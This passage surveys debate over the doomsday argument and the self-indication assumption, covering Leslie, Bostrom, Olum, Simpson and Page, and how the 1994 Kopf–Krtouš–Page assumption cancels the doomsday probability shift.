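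Leslie replied that the story resembles our situation only if the experiment happens once. Bostrom admits that this may sound ad hoc but thinks there is a reason for it, since with many repetitions groups of both sizes actually exist. Even so, he argues that Leslie has picked out the wrong feature, and that the relevant one is how many people exist whatever the outcome. Suppose a thousand people already exist and a single coin toss adds either ten more or one more. The added people make up about 1% of the population if there are ten of them and about 0.1% if there is only one. Learning that you were added by the toss therefore favours the larger group by nearly ten to one, even though the coin was tossed only once.

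Olum thinks there must be something wrong with a way of calculating probabilities if its odds differ so much from those at which one should bet. Leslie can reply that human history will not be repeated, but the difficulty arises even with a single toss. Exactly ten people occupy the first ten rooms however God's coin lands. If they are all 99% confident of heads, each should gladly accept a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $10 on tails. An onlooker who knows that the coin is fair expects them to lose an average of $4.50 each. Barlow's telephone caller and the people in the cells disagree in the same way. This doesn't refute Leslie, because the ten have an even chance of winning their single bet and he does not measure probability by average winnings. But he has to recommend risking $10 to win $1 on a fair coin, even though the bettors know nothing about the toss that the onlooker could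 not also know.

### An undecided future

In *Risking human extinction* (1999), Leslie accepts that the doomsday argument is weaker because the world is probably indeterministic. He goes further in *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), where he says that such arguments may not lead to a strongly pessimistic conclusion in a non-deterministic world. He still defended the argument in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010).

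Olum suggests why indeterminism might matter. Suppose the experimenter has to fill rooms 1 to 10 first, and the person in room 10 then tosses a coin and calls it. She fills the other 990 rooms only if he calls it wrong. To guarantee you a place and give you an equal chance of every room in use, she would have to put you in the first ten with certainty if he will be right, but with a probability of 1/100 if he will be wrong. She can't do this if nothing yet determines how the coin will land. Human births also happen in order, so if the future is open in the same way, the 60 billionth person was born before anything had settled whether the total would be 200 billion or 200 trillion.

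This would remove the doomsday shift altogether for dangers that depend on pure chance. Leslie concedes less, because he doubts that chance events will decide, for example, whether humanity survives its pollution crisis. He also worries that empty space may be only metastable, so that an energetic enough physics experiment could destroy everything. Whether space is metastable is already settled, even if nobody knows the answer, so indeterminism gives us no reason to drop the shift for that part of the risk.

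## How the paper relates to the self-indication assumption

In *The End of the World*, Leslie objected to a rule that then had no agreed name. Bostrom later called it the *self-indication assumption*, or SIA. Under this rule, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do, other things being equal. Nobody who proposed or defended the rule had defined it precisely, which Ćirković finds surprising, so Bostrom, who rejects it, supplied the definition as well as the name.

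To cancel the doomsday shift every time, the preference has to be proportional to the numbers. Bostrom spells this out: a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the credence. If $h_n$ is the hypothesis that n observers exist, then

$$P_{\mathrm{SIA}}(h_n)=a\,n\,P(h_n),$$

where the constant a makes the probabilities add up to one. Now let $h_n$ be the hypothesis that human history contains n people, and use P₀ as the prior. The constant is then 1/E₀, and the formula is Assumption 2. Kopf and colleagues never use the name SIA, and their assumption is narrower, because it counts only the people in human histories, whereas SIA counts every observer there is.

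### Who found the cancellation

Bostrom credits Dieks with first using something like the self-indication assumption (SIA) against the doomsday argument, in 1992, though "not very transparently". He credits Kopf, Krtouš and Page with first showing, in 1994, that SIA exactly cancels the argument's probability shift. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found the objection independently in 1999, and Bostrom recommends Olum's version, published in 2002, for its clarity. Olum and Ćirković also name Dieks as the first to raise the objection, although Ćirković reports that Dieks has strong reservations about SIA.

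It is unclear whether Kopf, Krtouš and Page had read Dieks's article. They do not cite it, though they cite Leslie's 1992 article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, which begins on the page after Dieks's ends.

### What the observers are divided between

The same formula covers three different kinds of uncertainty. In one, small and large civilisations coexist in known proportions, and Bostrom accepts the cancellation. This requires only SSA, because everyone being counted actually exists. He uses it to answer Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, who objected that if you applied the doomsday argument to the minutes of your own life, you should expect to die before you finished reading their article. Other people's lives count too, and we know roughly how long they last, so being at an early moment of your life gives you no extra reason to expect an early death.

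Kopf, Krtouš and Page wrote about a theory that gives probabilities to various possible human histories, perhaps only one of which ever happens. Bostrom credits them with also demonstrating the cancellation for coexisting civilisations. That is a different case, though the algebra is the same, and he rejects the weighting when the extra people are merely possible.

You can also be unsure which theory is true. Leslie's worry about metastable space is an example, since no chance event will decide whether space is metastable. Olum extends the weighting to such cases, for example in his answer to Leslie about Marochnik's planets.

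A 1% estimate of early extinction usually mixes chance with ignorance about which theory is correct. Assumption 2 cancels the doomsday argument's shift for the whole 1% only if you also weight rival theories by population. The paper's reason for starting from P₀ is that a theory of human histories would supply it, but this doesn't show how to weigh one such theory against another.

### When the sizes of civilisations are unknown

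Bostrom holds that the doomsday argument regains some force if other civilisations exist but we don't know how many of them are small. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that SIA cannot prevent this. He pictures civilisations as urns and their members as numbered balls. Suppose ten urns hold twenty balls in total, and a ball drawn at random from all twenty has the number 3. An arrangement with five number 3s is then five times as likely as an arrangement with only one. For a given number of balls, larger urns mean fewer low numbers, so drawing a low number is evidence that urns are small on average.

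Simpson assumes a power-law distribution of civilisation sizes and a vague prior for the smallest size, and gets the same posterior as Gott, proportional to 1/N². Assuming about 140 million births a year, he estimates a 13% chance that humanity will not survive the 21st century.

This result depends on holding the number of balls fixed. Suppose every civilisation has 200 billion members on one theory and 200 trillion on another. If a million civilisations arise on either theory, the second has a thousand times as many observers. SIA multiplies its odds by a thousand and our low birth rank divides them by a thousand, so there is no shift. Simpson instead assumes that the total number of observers doesn't depend on how large civilisations grow, so a universe of large civilisations has proportionally fewer of them. SIA then favours neither theory, and the full shift from our birth rank remains.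 But the number of civilisations presumably depends on stars, planets and early evolution, and it is hard to see why fewer would arise because the ones that do will last longer. The more natural assumption is that the number of civilisations doesn't depend on how long they last, in which case SIA still cancels the shift.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment in which physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. Nothing else favours either theory, and a simple experiment would decide between them. A philosopher tells the physicists not to run it, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely.

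Suppose they run the experiment anyway, with a one-in-a-million chance of a wrong answer, and the result supports the smaller universe. The philosopher should still favour the larger one by a million to one.

The self-indication assumption favors a large total number of observers. For humans, taking birth rank into account cancels this preference, and we know roughly how many humans came before us. The preference remains when we consider all the observers in the universe, because we don't know our rank among them.

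The objection therefore counts much more against the general rule than against the 1994 result, but it still has some force against Assumption 2. Anyone who accepts that assumption must be 99.999% sure of the larger human total before considering her birth rank, and Bostrom thinks such confidence is wrong in small thought experiments as well as in cosmology.

Olum has two replies. First, he is willing to accept that the philosopher is right. If a single agreed theory implied that many universes exist, some a trillion times larger than others, everybody would expect to be in a large one, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to possible universes. Second, he suggests that theories with enormous numbers of observers may deserve a very low prior. If a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today, you refuse, and you still refuse if he raises the offer to $10 million, so your confidence in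 him must fall at least as fast as the offer grows. If the prior of a cosmological theory falls in the same way as its universe gets larger, SIA only cancels that fall, and the physicists still need their experiment to decide between the theories.

This second reply creates a problem if one extends it to theories about human survival, because reducing a theory's prior in proportion to the number of humans it predicts has the same effect as the doomsday argument's factor of 1/N. Olum proposes the discount for the size of the universe, which may have little to do with how long humanity lasts, but he would need a reason not to apply it to human survival as well.

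### Infinite universes and begging the question

Bostrom also considers two hypotheses, that the universe has finitely many observers and that it has infinitely many. If both have some prior probability, SIA makes the infinite one certain. He objects that you can't settle an open scientific question just by noticing that you exist. Olum's discount doesn't help much, because it would reduce the prior of an infinite universe to zero, and zero times infinity has no definite value.

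The 1994 calculation largely avoids this problem. It compares finite human totals and ignores everyone else in the universe, so it doesn't make an infinite universe any more likely. If the expected human total is infinite, Assumption 2 fails, but the final formula still holds.

Bostrom's remaining charge is that using SIA against the doomsday argument begs the question, because SIA's most attractive feature is that it cancels that argument. He allows that this might be reason enough to accept SIA if the doomsday conclusion were intolerable and nothing else avoided it, but he thinks something else does. The charge partly applies to Kopf and colleagues, because calling Assumption 2 the simplest assumption gives a believer in the doomsday argument little reason to accept it.

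Olum gives a reason for weighting by population that doesn't depend on disliking the doomsday argument's conclusion. Suppose a nearby star has a 90% chance of becoming a supernova, which would devastate Earth without killing everyone. We commit to colonising space if it explodes and not otherwise, and colonisation would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand. Doomsday reasoning then lowers the probability of the explosion from 90% to about 0.9%, because we would be unusually early humans if it happened. The probability drops this way even if the star has already exploded and the light hasn't reached us yet. With the weighting by population, it stays at 90%.

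Ćirković replies that backward causation is not impossible in principle, and that no contradiction arises here because nothing in the plan undoes its own cause. He also stresses that these probabilities measure our ignorance, not physical chances. This removes the threat of contradiction, but people would still be treating their own building plans as reassurance about a star. Since the example concerns two possible histories with known chances, it supports the part of SIA that the 1994 paper relies on.

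### Page's later papers

Page continued to write about how to count observers, mostly in cosmology, and did not always keep to Assumption 2. In *Observational Consequences of Many-Worlds Quantum Theory* (1999), his answer depends on whether all the histories that a theory describes really happen. In a *single-history* version of quantum theory, only one of them does, and Page weights each history by its probability alone. In a *many-worlds* version, they all happen, each with a *measure*, which is roughly the extent to which it exists, and he also weights each history by how much observation it contains.

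Page's companion paper, *Can Quantum Cosmology Give Observational Consequences of Many-Worlds Quantum Theory?*, explains this with lottery tickets. In a single-history theory, each world gets tickets in proportion to its probability, and the draw decides which world exists. In a many-worlds theory, every observer in a world gets the same number of tickets as the world got in the single-history theory.

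If the smaller human total has a 1% chance and only one history is real, the tickets for the two totals are in the ratio 1 to 99. P(N) then equals P₀(N), and the doomsday shift follows. If both histories are real, the ratio is 1 to 99,000, as under Assumption 2, and the shift cancels. Page does not apply his rule to the doomsday argument in these papers or cite the 1994 paper, so the conflict is a matter of interpretation. He notes that weighting a single history by its observers would remove the difference between the two kinds of theory, and says he assumes no such weighting.

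In a later paper, *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007), Page supposes a 99.9% chance of a small universe with one civilisation and a 0.1% chance of a large one with a million. He starts with 10% confidence in many worlds. On seeing that the universe is large, he becomes more than 99% confident, because this was unlikely under a single-history theory. If he had also weighted the single histories by population, he would have stayed at 10%. Olum thinks it very strange that our risk of extinction should depend on an interpretation of quantum mechanics, but Page uses this dependence to test the interpretations.

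For comparing theories, Page has a further rule. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki had argued that no evidence supports the assumption that we are typical observers. Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, answers with a *normalisation principle*. If $T_i$ is a theory and the $D_j$ are all the different things one might observe, then

$$\sum_j P(D_j\mid T_i)=1.$$

Suppose that on some theory one observer sees $D_1$ and 999 see $D_2$. Both observations certainly occur, but you make only one of them, so Page gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.999. He compares this to Bostrom's strengthened version of SSA, in which you reason as if your present moment of experience were chosen at random from all such moments. *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (Page 2014) describes a contest in which each theorist divides one unit of probability among possible observations, and judges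 then set the priors by simplicity.

Under this principle, every theory gives a probability of one to your observing something, so the mere fact that you do can't favour a theory with more observers. The presumptuous philosopher's argument therefore fails. If the two universes differ only in size, both theories assign the same probability to each possible observation, so they remain equally likely.

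But the doomsday shift returns when theories disagree about the human future. Suppose humans are the only observers, each has about the same amount of experience, and all the histories are real. The 1994 formulas then give the probability of your birth rank on a theory T as

$$P(N_0\mid T)=\frac{P_0(N\ge N_0\mid T)}{E_0(T)}.$$

Two theories will usually have different values of E₀, so it no longer cancels. Suppose the smaller total has a 1% chance on an optimistic theory and a 99% chance on a pessimistic one. E₀ is then about 198 trillion people on the optimistic theory and 2.2 trillion on the pessimistic one. If you begin with even odds between the theories, your birth rank makes the pessimistic one about 90 times as likely as the optimistic one, and the probability of the smaller total rises from 50% to about 98%. Under SIA, you would first multiply each theory's prior by its E₀, and the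 probability of the smaller total would stay at 50%.

The table gives the probability of the smaller total after you learn your birth rank, starting from 1% in each case. Humans are the only observers in the second and third rows.

| What you are unsure about | SIA | Page's rules, all histories real | Page's rules, one history real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether ours is one of the 1% of existing civilisations that are small | 1% | 1% | 1% |
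| How chance will turn out, on an agreed theory | 1% | 1% | 91% |
| Which of two theories is true, each with a fixed total | 1% | 91% | 91% |

Page's later principles fit Assumption 2 for chances within a theory only if all the histories are real, as he believes they are. The principles don't fit SIA's treatment of rival theories. The normalisation principle does allow a factor for population in the priors, which Page regards as subjective. He recommends basing them on simplicity instead, and has suggested making each theory twice as probable as the next simplest.

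Page has also had doubts about counting observers within a theory. In *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe* (2009), he says that "traditionally many of us" weighted by the number of observers, but that this causes trouble in a universe that lasts forever. Random fluctuations would eventually produce endless short-lived observers with disordered experiences, known as Boltzmann brains, and they would far outnumber ordinary people. He tries dividing the number of observations in each history by its volume in space and time, which favours universes that end fairly soon, though he remains "rather sceptical" of the idea. Dividing by volume would not bring back the doomsday argument for humanity, because the volume cancels if the universe is equally large and long-lasting whether humans die out early or late.

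### SIA in recent work

*Universal Doomsday* (2013) cites the 1994 paper alongside Dieks, Bartha and Hitchcock, and Olum. More recent work on life in the universe mostly concerns the general rule. Brewer and colleagues object to using SIA on its own because of the presumptuous philosopher problem, and their method keeps the factor of 1/N. In a universe a trillion times larger, someone with exactly your memories is a trillion times as likely to exist (as long as the probability remains small) but a trillion times less likely to be picked at random from everyone who exists, so neither theory gains. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman therefore avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem but keep the doomsday shift.

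*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) applies SIA to the search for extraterrestrial life. SIA implies that we should expect to live in a universe full of civilisations, so it is puzzling that we have detected none, even though astronomers have searched only a small part of the sky. The proposed explanation is that something suppresses observers, and the paper takes this as tacit support for its own model, in which a destructive "infection" does so. One could equally take the lack of detections as a reason to doubt SIA. The 1994 cancellation doesn't help us choose between these responses, because we don't know our birth rank among all the civilisations in the universe and so can't use it to offset SIA's preference for a crowded universe.
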